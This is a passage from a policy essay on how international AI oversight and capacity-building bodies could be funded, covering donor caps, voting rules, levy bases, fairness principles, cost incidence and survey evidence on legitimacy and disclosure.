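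A small fee can still distort an audit if the company chooses its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random checks. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

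### Safeguards

A pool that separates payers from inspectors would be easy to copy. Developers would pay into a common account, and the oversight body would assign evaluators and pay them from it at a set rate. No evaluator would then lose work by failing a particular company's model. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller pool, so somebody else has to decide its size. The American board that inspects auditing firms goes further by getting most of its money from listed companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the auditors it inspects.

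For donations, Curl recommends three rules from the international lawyer Kristina Daugirdas. A project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should supply more than a set share, and the organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it accepts. For example, it might accept money for vaccines, but not money that can buy only vaccines made in the donor's country.

A cap on each donor's share has a price. If the cap is c and the other donors give D, the largest donor can give at most

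D × c / (1 − c)

Suppose small donors offer the capacity-building fund $600 million and one large donor offers $400 million. If no donor may provide more than 25 percent of the budget, the fund could accept only $200 million from the large donor, and its budget would fall from $1 billion to $800 million. Requiring a minimum number of donors would cost the fund less, but it does little to limit a large donor's influence if that donor gives 95 percent and the rest give token sums.

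Longer budget periods make threats less frequent. If members approved $800 million for four years, a government that disliked an evaluation in the second year would have to wait two years before it could bargain over the next budget. This works only if the commitments are binding. The US agreements with WHO ended as soon as the US government announced its withdrawal.

Writing the charge into a treaty would prevent annual bargaining, but a treaty is hard to amend. A fixed sum of $200 million would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years at 3 percent inflation, while a fixed percentage of revenue would give the body a financial interest in the industry's growth. The best compromise is probably a sum that rises automatically with inflation and that members can increase by a large majority.

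Rules on conflicts of interest limit who can pay for what. WHO does not take money from tobacco or arms companies, or from any company for a project in which that company has a direct commercial interest. Foundations are harder to classify. After the American withdrawal, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pledged WHO up to $58 million through 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US*. The foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and WHO advises governments on medicines that the company sells. An AI body would have the same problem with the OpenAI non-profit, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The body could accept such money for scholarships and refuse it for model evaluations. Evaluators should also have to sell any shares in developers and wait a year or two before going to work for one.

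### Votes and money

Members can also separate payment from voting power. At CERN each member state has one vote, however much it pays. Curl suggests that an AI body might do the same so that developing countries have a real say.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to members that pay in more. Each member has a quota, based mainly on the size and openness of its economy, that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. Every member also gets the same small number of basic votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent of all votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 percent.

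There is good evidence that the largest shareholders use this power. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied up to 314 IMF loan programmes from 1992 to 2008. Loans to countries that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council at the time had about 30 percent fewer conditions. The most likely explanation is that the main shareholders were trading easier terms for support on the Council.

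If an AI body copied the IMF's rule and set both payments and votes by the UN scale of assessments, the United States would have 22 percent of the votes and China 20 percent. Each could veto any decision that needed 85 percent, including decisions about its own laboratories. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would have about 75 percent of them and could win any ordinary vote alone.

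One vote per member creates the opposite problem. If all 193 UN members joined, the roughly 130 countries that together pay about a tenth of the budget would have two-thirds of the votes. They could approve a larger budget that the other members would mostly pay for. Rich countries might then move their money into earmarked donations, which they control, and leave the assessed budget small. CERN avoids this partly because its members are few and fairly similar in wealth.

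At the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, a decision that lacks consensus needs the support of 60 percent of the members and of donors that provide 60 percent of the contributions. If an AI institution adopted this rule and set contributions on the UN scale, the United States and China would together provide 42 percent and could block a decision jointly, but neither could do so alone. The rule seems reasonable for the budget. Members should not vote on whether a particular model has passed its tests, because a government could then find allies to protect its own companies.

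### Philanthropy as a first funder

All of these rules take time to negotiate. In 2024, Harris and Deb proposed that philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to start an interim AI institution immediately. It would employ 50 to 60 experts for three years to build a prototype of a global system for licensing and registering models, work on shared technical standards, and help governments write compatible AI laws. The UN could then take over the institution.

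The main argument for foundation funding is speed. Foundations can decide within months, while governments hesitate to restrain their own companies before other governments restrain theirs. A working prototype would also show how much the work costs. A $60 million gift would provide $20 million a year for three years, a tenth of the oversight body's annual budget. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue have reduced the need for another forum, but neither tests or licenses models.

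Harris and Deb point to the broadcaster Ted Turner, who promised $1 billion to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than that in dues. The money went to UN programmes through a new foundation, and UN officials helped decide how it was spent. They also cite the Gates Foundation, which has given WHO well over $5 billion since 1998. That example can equally be read as a warning, because WHO came to depend on a donor that no electorate can remove.

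The proposal addresses part of the danger. It calls for checks on the funders' power, and it uses the word "interim" because a permanent body would need a democratic mandate. Deb wrote the paper while a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy, and so is not a neutral judge of the idea.

The first funders would choose the first director, and the director would choose the staff and decide which risks to study. A later transfer to the UN would not undo those choices. Much of the money available for AI policy comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of them would lose money if an oversight body slowed the industry.

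Daugirdas's rules would help. With a cap of 20 percent per donor, at least five foundations would have to contribute, and an independent panel could appoint the director. The founding documents should also set a closing date, so that governments could not rely on philanthropists indefinitely. Governments might, however, let the institution close rather than fund it. Turner had hoped to clear the American debt to the UN, but 29 years later the United States still owes billions.

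## What a fair share is

A funding rule can stop payers from controlling an institution and still charge the wrong people. People arguing about who should pay for AI institutions appeal to four principles, often in the same speech, though each would divide the cost differently: those able to pay should pay, those who benefit should pay, those who create the risk should pay, and those who built on a common inheritance of data and knowledge owe a return on it.

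### Ability to pay

Under the ability principle, each payer contributes according to the income it has left after meeting basic needs. The argument is:

1. Everyone has a reason to want the institution's work done.
2. Losing a dollar hurts a poor payer more than a rich one.
3. When people pay for something together, nobody should have to make a bigger sacrifice than anyone else.
4. So richer payers should pay more.

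How much more a rich country should pay than a poor one depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, everyone makes an equal sacrifice by paying the same percentage of their income. If it rises more slowly than that, the percentage should rise with income, as it roughly does under the UN's discount for low income.

Norway is rich and has no frontier developer, so its taxpayers might ask why they should pay to inspect laboratories in California. One answer is that a dangerous model could harm Norwegians too. The reason to contribute to the capacity-building fund is that a duty to help does not normally depend on having caused the need. Someone who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond should do so, whoever pushed the child in. But if the person who pushed the child is also there, that person should go in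 first. Similarly, those who create the risks from AI should be the first to pay for oversight, so the Norwegian objection to funding the oversight body still has some force.

The ability principle supports charging states on national income and companies on profit, although a charge on profit would miss OpenAI.

### Benefit

Under the benefit principle, each payer contributes in proportion to what it gains from AI:

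1. AI is worth more to the people who use and sell it when somebody checks that it is safe.
2. Somebody has to pay for the checking.
3. It is unfair to enjoy the results of a joint effort and leave the cost to others.
4. So users and sellers should pay in line with their gains.

The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the third premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and argued that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe a day's work in return, because people owe nothing for benefits they did not ask for. AI customers do ask for the product and pay for it, so the principle supports a charge on AI sales better than a charge on countries for being generally safer.

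Sales are only a rough measure of the benefit from AI. A customer who would have paid $50 for a $20 subscription gains $30, while the developer gains $20 minus its costs. People who use a free model also benefit, but their gain doesn't appear in any company's revenue.

Guterres made a version of this argument for the capacity-building fund. UN Geneva reported that he called $3 billion a small price for spreading AI in a way that also benefits "the businesses building AI". This is plausible, since people who learn to use AI may become customers.

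### Risk

Under the risk principle, each payer contributes in proportion to the harm it can expect to cause others, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

1. Frontier development exposes people to dangers that they have not agreed to and cannot avoid.
2. The world needs an oversight body only because of those dangers.
3. Whoever chooses a dangerous activity for their own gain should pay to control it.
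4. So developers should pay for oversight.

Nobody can measure the risk well, and compute can be a poor proxy for it. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. A careless rival uses a tenth of the compute but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same damage, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year. A levy on compute would charge the rival a tenth of what the first developer pays, when it should pay ten times as much.

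A levy can still be reasonable if it covers the cost of inspection rather than the cost of the harm, because larger training runs usually need more testing. Christoph's multiplier for weak safeguards would make the amount charged better reflect the risk.

Developers might also come to see the payment as permission. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar at day-care centres in Israel, where more parents collected their children late after the centres began fining them for it. An oversight body should therefore never accept money in place of a passed test.

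Training compute is the best available levy base for applying this principle. Risk is a much weaker reason to charge developers for the capacity-building fund, unless AI causes job losses in the countries the fund supports.

### A common inheritance

Under the inheritance principle, a company that makes a valuable product from data and knowledge that others created owes them part of the value. Two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, make the case for generative AI. Their argument is roughly:

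1. Developers trained their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission, and on a wider commons of people's conversations, faces and voices.
2. The models could not do what they do without this material.
3. Everyone has an equal claim on the commons.
4. So developers owe the public a share of what they made from it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would collect the debt through a one-time tax that companies pay in shares. Unlike a profit tax, it would apply to loss-making companies immediately. They cite a recent settlement in which the facial-recognition company Clearview gave the people it had injured a 23 percent stake.

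But everyone builds on what others knew. A novelist who has read Dickens owes Dickens's heirs nothing, and people still have their own words after a model has learned from them. The argument also provides no basis for setting the levy's rate. Removing one person's writing would hardly change a model, but removing everyone's would leave no model. The public's contribution therefore seems to be worth either almost nothing or the model's full value, depending on whether it is measured person by person or all together.

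Defenders of the inheritance principle can reply that AI developers, unlike novelists, copy whole libraries and then compete with every author in them. Governments have also set rates for shared resources without calculating each party's exact contribution, as they did with seabed royalties. The principle seems to give developers a good reason to pay something, but the amount would be a political decision.

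It is also unclear who should receive the money. English accounts for more than two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers have used for training. If people received money according to how much data they supplied, most of it would go to rich countries. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how companies mine their national data and benefit fairly from it. But a small country with little text online would have little to bargain with. Only the principle that every person has an equal claim to the money clearly supports paying it into a fund for poor countries.

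The principle supports a charge on AI revenue or a transfer of shares. If the capacity-building fund spent 4 percent of its endowment a year, it would need an endowment of $25 billion to spend $1 billion annually. That endowment would equal 1.7 percent of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An oversight body should not hold such shares, because its budget would then depend on the success of a company it inspects.

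### No base fits all four

| Base | Ability | Benefit | Risk | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | Close fit | Loose | Poor | Poor |
| AI revenue | Loose | Close fit | Loose | Close fit |
| Company profit | Close fit | Loose | Poor | Loose |
| Training compute | Poor | Loose | Close fit | Poor |

A single base, however well designed, could satisfy all four principles only if every payer's means, gains, risks and debts were in the same proportion. Norway has a lot of money and creates almost no AI risk, while a start-up with a dangerous model may create a lot of risk and make no profit. Charging the start-up more than Norway would violate the ability principle, and charging it less would violate the risk principle.

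It makes more sense to choose principles according to what the money is for. Risk is the best reason for developers to pay for oversight. Ability to pay and inheritance are better reasons for rich countries and large developers to fund capacity-building.

### Hard cases

China has the world's second-largest economy, but its income per person is close to the world average. Under the UN scale, it would pay $40 million for the oversight body, or about 3 cents per person, compared with 13 cents in the United States. Whether China should pay more depends on how much income to set aside for basic needs. The climate researchers Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and Sivan Kartha proposed ignoring each person's first $7,500 of income when dividing the costs of climate policy. If every Chinese resident had $12,500 a year and every American $75,000, China's total income would be about two-thirds of America's,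 but its income above $7,500 per person would be less than a third. This is a reason to charge the Chinese government less, but not Chinese developers, which create risks and use the world's writing just as American ones do.

The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses, partly for OpenAI. If it had computing power equal to a million H100s, it would owe the oversight body about $13 million under a charge on states' compute, more than ten times what it would owe under the UN scale. The country could afford this, but if OpenAI trains a model there, OpenAI bears most of the responsibility for the risk, so charging whoever rents the chips would be fairer. The Emirates would still owe a levy on the models its own institutes train.

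Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has had no seat at the UN since 1971, so it is not on the UN scale. If an AI body treated Taiwan's income as the UN treats Germany's, Taiwan would pay around 1 percent of the budget, or $2 million towards the oversight body and $10 million towards the fund. A levy on chips leaving the factory would instead make Taiwan collect much of the budget for a body that China might prevent it from joining. Chip buyers would probably bear most of the cost, so the main unfairness would be that Taiwan had no say. The World Trade Organization avoids this by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, which pays its own dues.

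A poor country that uses AI heavily but builds none may gain a lot from it. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4 percent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Suppose a country has 20 million people with an average income of $1,000, and they spend $100 million a year on foreign AI. The country would pay about $153,000 toward the oversight body's budget if its share were based on that spending, but about $12,000 on the UN scale. In this case, ability to pay should count for more than benefit. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments with high debts have little money for costly AI industrial policies but can still help businesses adopt the technology. A charge on use would make that cheaper option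 more expensive.

The developer of a free open-weight model can argue that it has already given back what it inherited by releasing the model to everyone. The UN Secretary-General notes that people in poorer places can adapt shared models instead of building new ones. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly, argued in China Daily in September 2026 that China's open models lower the barriers to entry and let countries adapt AI to their own languages. These benefits strengthen the case for charging the developer less for the capacity-building fund, but the risk principle still applies, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A large training run would cost the developer $10 million under the levy on training compute, but $0.8 million a year under the levy on AI revenue. A university could not pay $10 million, so its funders or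 cloud provider might have to.

### Who bears the cost

The company that sends the payment may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the final division of the cost its incidence. In a competitive market, the share of a small levy that customers bear is roughly

S / (S + D)

where S is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If both are 2, customers bear half. If chips are so scarce that developers cannot serve more customers at any price, S is close to zero and the developers bear almost everything. If developers can easily add capacity, most of the levy reaches customers.

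Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the developer must pay a levy of 1 percent of its AI revenue. To keep $20 after the levy, it has to charge $20.20 ($20 ÷ 0.99).

| Passed on to customers | New monthly price | Extra cost a year | Share of a $1,000 income | Share of a $75,000 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly | $20.20 | $2.42 | 0.24% | 0.003% |
| Half | $20.10 | $1.21 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
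| Not at all | $20.00 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The same $2.42 takes 75 times as large a share of the poorer user's income. But few people with an income of $1,000 would spend $240 of it on a subscription. Schools, clinics and start-ups are more likely to pay the increase, and companies might also offer less for free. Many of the poorest people would pay nothing because they do not use AI. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online, according to figures cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026).

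Technology companies have passed similar charges on to their customers. After Britain introduced its 2 percent digital services tax, Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown there and Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 2 percent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to bear most of their proposed tax. This outcome is more plausible for a one-time transfer of shares than for a levy on revenue, because the transfer does not make it more expensive to serve another customer. But if investors expected a second tax, they might put less money into AI, and customers could eventually pay through higher prices.

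The simplest protection is to exempt sales in low-income countries. If these countries accounted for 1 percent of AI sales, the rate elsewhere would only have to rise from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. The exemption works only if developers keep their prices lower there, which governments would have to check. A threshold that exempts small developers helps less, because it would spare a start-up in Nairobi the levy on its own sales but not the higher price it pays OpenAI for the underlying model.

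An institution can also spend the proceeds where the burden is heaviest. If developers passed on the whole of a 1 percent levy, the country in the earlier example would pay an extra $1 million a year for its $100 million of AI. At OpenAI and Anthropic's present revenue, the levy would raise $1.3 billion, enough to give 100 countries $13 million each. The country would gain $12 million overall, but an exemption would still be worth having because the clinic with the higher bill might not get a grant.

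### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), all states share a duty, but those that have more means and did more to cause the problem must do more. The principle comes from climate policy. The 1992 UN climate convention contains the phrase, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that developing countries supported the principle because industrialised ones were responsible for most past emissions.

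Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, brought the principle to the UN's first Dialogue on AI in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They want global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South, and a public computing facility modelled on CERN. They argue partly that the South already supplies much of the industry's labour, minerals, energy and water.

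CBDR combines the ability and risk principles, but only the ability principle carries over easily to AI. Carbon dioxide emitted decades ago is still warming the planet, whereas most of the harm people fear from AI would come from future models. Where the workers who supply AI's labour and minerals are underpaid, the injustice is real, but a cobalt miner's claim is against the mining company and its customers, and a grant to the miner's government might not settle it. Data inheritance is a better historical basis for CBDR, because developers have already used the data.

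The climate convention also shows the danger of fixing a list of payers. In 1992 it listed the rich countries that had to provide finance. China and the Gulf states were not on the list and still have no such obligation. An AI body would do better to use a formula that it updates every few years.

Governments in the South want different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from September 2026. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. India stressed each country's right to develop its own models. Argentina promised AI companies tax incentives and no pre-emptive regulation, which would fit badly with a levy.

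Some proposals avoid the question of which states owe money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, suggests funds, bonds and debt relief much like those in the UN Secretary-General's report. It would tie the debt relief to targets for building AI capacity. Okolo and Raji focus more on who designs the rules, and argue that these countries should help write agreements from the start instead of signing finished texts. They point to the African AI declaration of 2025, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed.

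Rich governments have generally accepted the aim of closing the AI gap but not an obligation to pay for it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on equal access to AI by consensus, Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported. The co-chairs of the 2026 Dialogue observed growing agreement that "sustained investment" is essential, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but did not say who should pay. No rich government appears to have accepted common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a rule for funding AI bodies. In climate talks, the United States and others have long rejected any reading of the principle that would make them liable for past emissions.

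The American government has gone further and opposed the UN's role in AI. AP (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026. In November a UN committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in AI and development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan opposed the draft, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. The vote was not about funding, though Zambia raised the issue, abstaining because poorer countries had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

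## How transparent and fair funding affects trust

A fair funding formula may do little for an AI body's reputation, because few people will read the formula. An institution has normative legitimacy if it meets moral standards, such as justice and democracy, that give it a right to exercise authority. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe it exercises its authority appropriately. If an inspectorate secretly took money from a developer, this would damage its normative legitimacy immediately, but its perceived legitimacy only once somebody found out.

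Trust also depends on who is judging. Most people know little about how international bodies work and judge one by whether it seems competent and honest. A government has to decide whether to act on the body's findings, so it will want to know whether a rival's money shaped them. A developer that hands over an unreleased model cares whether its secrets are safe and whether inspectors treat its competitors the same way. High public confidence would not reassure that developer, but it would make it easier for governments to keep funding the body.

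The choice of whom to consult about funding can affect trust before a body exists. The UN Secretary-General developed the options for the Global Fund for AI "in consultation with potential contributors" and the UN system, a description that omits potential recipients. Okolo and Raji object that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

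Once the body is working, governments can see whether the largest payers get their way, and later judge its results. Results may matter most to people closely involved in regulation. In an experiment with 752 politicians, officials, and representatives of interest groups and regulated companies in six countries, trust in a regulatory agency depended on how well it performed, not on whether it was national or European.

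### Cost-sharing and public support

The best evidence on cost-sharing comes from climate policy. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) surveyed 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 2,500 in the United States. Each person chose between two hypothetical climate agreements, four times. The agreements varied randomly and independently in their cost to households, the rule for dividing costs between countries, the number of countries taking part, those countries' share of emissions, who would monitor compliance, and the penalty for missing a target. This design, called a conjoint experiment, allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

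The least popular rule was that only rich countries pay. People were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement that divided costs by current emissions than that one. Dividing costs by past emissions, or having rich countries pay more than poor ones, had a similar effect. The respondents showed no clear preference between charging polluters and charging those able to pay, but they disliked exempting poor countries. They all lived in rich countries, so self-interest may explain part of this.

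If people feel the same about AI, the UN scale's minimum contribution may have value beyond the money it raises, because a German minister could say that everyone contributes. Shielding poorer members, as the IAEA did, would weaken that argument.

Other features mattered more than the cost-sharing rule. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 160 increased support by 15 points, and doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP reduced it by 10. ECONtribute, a German research cluster, describes a related study in which German support for a carbon price fell by seven points when the monthly cost to a household rose from €39 to €77, but by only about five points if other industrialised countries also imposed high costs. If the United States stayed out of an AI body, its absence could therefore hurt the body more than an imperfect cost-sharing rule would.

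A small coalition may still win public support. Good Authority, a political science website, reports on experiments about climate aid in Germany and the United States. The researchers think voters could accept a scheme in which only five to ten countries pay. They advise paying more attention to fair burden-sharing among donors and efficient use of the money than to historical responsibility.

An AI body would also cost households much less than climate policy. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports an April 2021 conjoint experiment with 1,751 Americans on a global vaccination agreement. Support was 7 points lower at a cost of $5 per household than at $1, and 18 points lower at $20. On the UN scale, the United States would pay $44 million a year for the oversight body, or about 37 cents for each of its roughly 120 million households. The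 capacity-building fund would cost each household $1.83. Amounts this small should have little effect on support, but politicians who oppose the body will quote the total cost.

### Procedures and results

Fair cost-sharing might also make people trust the institution itself, which is different from supporting an agreement. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) lists contributions in line with members' means as one form of fair procedure, but its experiment tested a different form, equal say in decisions.

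About 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States took part in a survey experiment in late 2016. Some read a short positive statement about an international organisation, while a control group read nothing. All rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the average rating differed from the control group's.

| What the statement described | Increase in confidence |
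|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

These averages combine results for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. The IMF gained from every statement except the one on equal say, while the UN's climate work had no statistically significant gain from any of them.

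This does not mean that procedures are irrelevant to climate bodies, because the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Each group had about 820 people. If s is the standard deviation of the answers and n the size of each group, the smallest difference that a comparison will detect four times out of five is about

4 × s / √n

If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, which is a guess, that is 0.35 points. An effect of 0.26 points would usually go undetected. An experiment about an AI body would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small.

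Other studies find that procedure matters. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, who found that people see global environmental bodies as more legitimate when civil society takes part. They also cite Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say. Both results favour keeping votes separate from payments.

It is less clear that a better reputation brings in money. In *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, Chang, Heinzel and Nielson tested messages about legitimacy in a field experiment that reached 20.8 million people in five countries. The effects on donations varied by country and organisation.

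### Telling people who pays

*At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the disclosure of an international body's funding. In July 2020, about 1,875 Americans read a description of either the UN or the World Bank. Some also read how much the United States pays, which for the UN was around $10 billion a year, about a fifth of its total budget. Others read about American influence, such as the veto in the Security Council.

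Telling people the cost reduced their support for funding by 0.155 points on a five-point scale, and 7.5 percent more people wanted to cut funding. Yet it had no significant effect on how fair, legitimate or trustworthy they thought the organisation was. Publishing how much a large contributor pays may therefore make its voters less willing to pay without changing their opinion of the organisation.

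Information about American influence raised support for funding by 0.101 points, though the result was only marginally significant. When people read about both cost and influence, the effects seemed to cancel out. Conservatives reacted more favourably to American influence than liberals did, and liberals tended to find it unfair. In a second experiment, conservatives would increase funding to secure influence, while liberals who learned that money buys influence wanted to cut funding. An AI body that gave its largest payers more power could therefore gain support among American conservatives and lose it among liberals.

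Neither of these experiments compared public money with company money, but research on science funding gives some idea of what to expect. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) found that Americans thought less of a health research partnership when it included a company. They summarised the result as "When industry funds science, credibility suffers" in Smithsonian Magazine's *People Don’t Trust Scientific Research When Companies Are Involved*.

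Members of the same team then tested whether safeguards would help, including a promise to publish all data and analyses. A single safeguard had at most a small benefit, and combining two or three added little. If this carries over to AI, an evaluator that partners with a developer would struggle to win back trust by explaining its rules. A compulsory levy collected by states might look less suspicious than a partnership, because the company would not have chosen the evaluator, but this is untested.

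No published experiment appears to have varied how an international AI body gets its money. A good experiment would describe the same inspectorate to all participants but vary who pays for it, such as governments, all developers through a compulsory levy, or a single developer through a donation. It would also vary the largest payer's share and whether the accounts were public. Participants should include officials and AI company staff as well as voters, since an inspectorate needs their cooperation.

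### What people want from AI governance

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People compared proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether authority was national or international.

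Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national authority were about a quarter as large and varied between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favoured international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States would provide 42 percent of an oversight body's budget if it were funded on the UN scale.

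People in China, Germany, the UK and the US wanted governments in charge, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured government over company authority more strongly than others. Company funding might therefore alienate educated professionals more than other people, though the experiment did not test funding.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country and 53 percent the European Union, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. This is another reason for the body to limit how much it depends on the United States and China, its two largest payers.

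People who trust AI companies may not object any less to those companies funding a regulator. On a related question, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), however, starts from the hypothesis that people who trust the industry want less regulation of it.

No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked whether AI companies should pay for international oversight. Faivre and Cen consider steady funding for oversight a strong reason to tax the industry, but there is no direct evidence that the public agrees. Most people would probably say yes if asked only whether companies should pay, because the question suggests that somebody else will bear the cost. According to *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, support for climate policy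 can erode quickly once a survey states the costs and who bears them. A useful poll on an AI levy would therefore mention that developers might raise their prices.

### When disclosure lowers trust

A list of donors reassures people only if they approve of the names and amounts on it, although supporters of transparency often assume that it increases trust. Public meetings did increase trust in the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, but such meetings, unlike donor lists, are reassuring in themselves.

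ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes research in which people trusted an economics paper less when they learned that its authors had a conflict of interest. That reaction is sensible, but readers also suspect conflicts that nobody has revealed, and so discount honest work. Only 2 percent of the economists surveyed believed their academic peers disclosed conflicts adequately. An honest institution can protect itself through disclosure only if people believe it has disclosed everything.

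Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advisers behave worse. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* discusses a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar on the advice of someone who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the difference. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. An AI evaluator that declares a developer's payment could feel similarly excused, which is another reason to fund evaluators from a common pool.

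Payers react to disclosure too. In American states that published drug companies' payments to doctors, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. After a federal disclosure law, companies paid more to fewer doctors. Small donors to an AI body might likewise leave to protect their reputations, which would make the body more dependent on large donors. A cap on each donor's share would limit that dependence.

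Secrecy about donors makes conflicts of interest harder to assess. The WHO Foundation, a charity that raises money for WHO, has accepted so many anonymous donations that researchers struggled to assess its conflicts of interest, according to *WHO Foundation’s growing ‘dark money’ problem raises conflict of interest concerns* by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The Gates Foundation publishes its grants. Researchers used that data to show that $4.5 billion of its $5.5 billion in grants to WHO was for infectious diseases, as CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports. They also criticised the conditions on the money. Disclosure thus exposed the Gates Foundation to criticism, but it also gave the public better evidence than the anonymous donors did.

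Regulators have reasons besides public approval to ask for disclosure. Kartal and Tremewan report that the head of OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, defended a request for funding sources as indispensable to the integrity of the evidence behind the agency's decisions. An AI inspectorate needs the same information about the research it relies on, even if publishing it makes people more sceptical.

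*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* tested messages about five organisations on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from governments and civil society groups affected perceived legitimacy more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* found that an organisation's reforms and statements do not raise support for it by themselves, but generally neutralise attacks from governments and protesters. Publishing its accounts could therefore help an AI body most when a hostile government accuses it of serving someone else's interests.

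### What an AI body should publish

Each payment should appear beside the rule used to calculate it. An entry that reads only "The United States pays $44 million" could provoke the reaction that Brutger and Clark found. A better entry would also give the payment's share of the budget (22 percent), the country's share of world income (about a quarter), and the amounts other members pay. Nobody has tested whether this context softens the reaction, but it would at least make the figure harder to misuse.

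| Subject | Public record | Confidential record |
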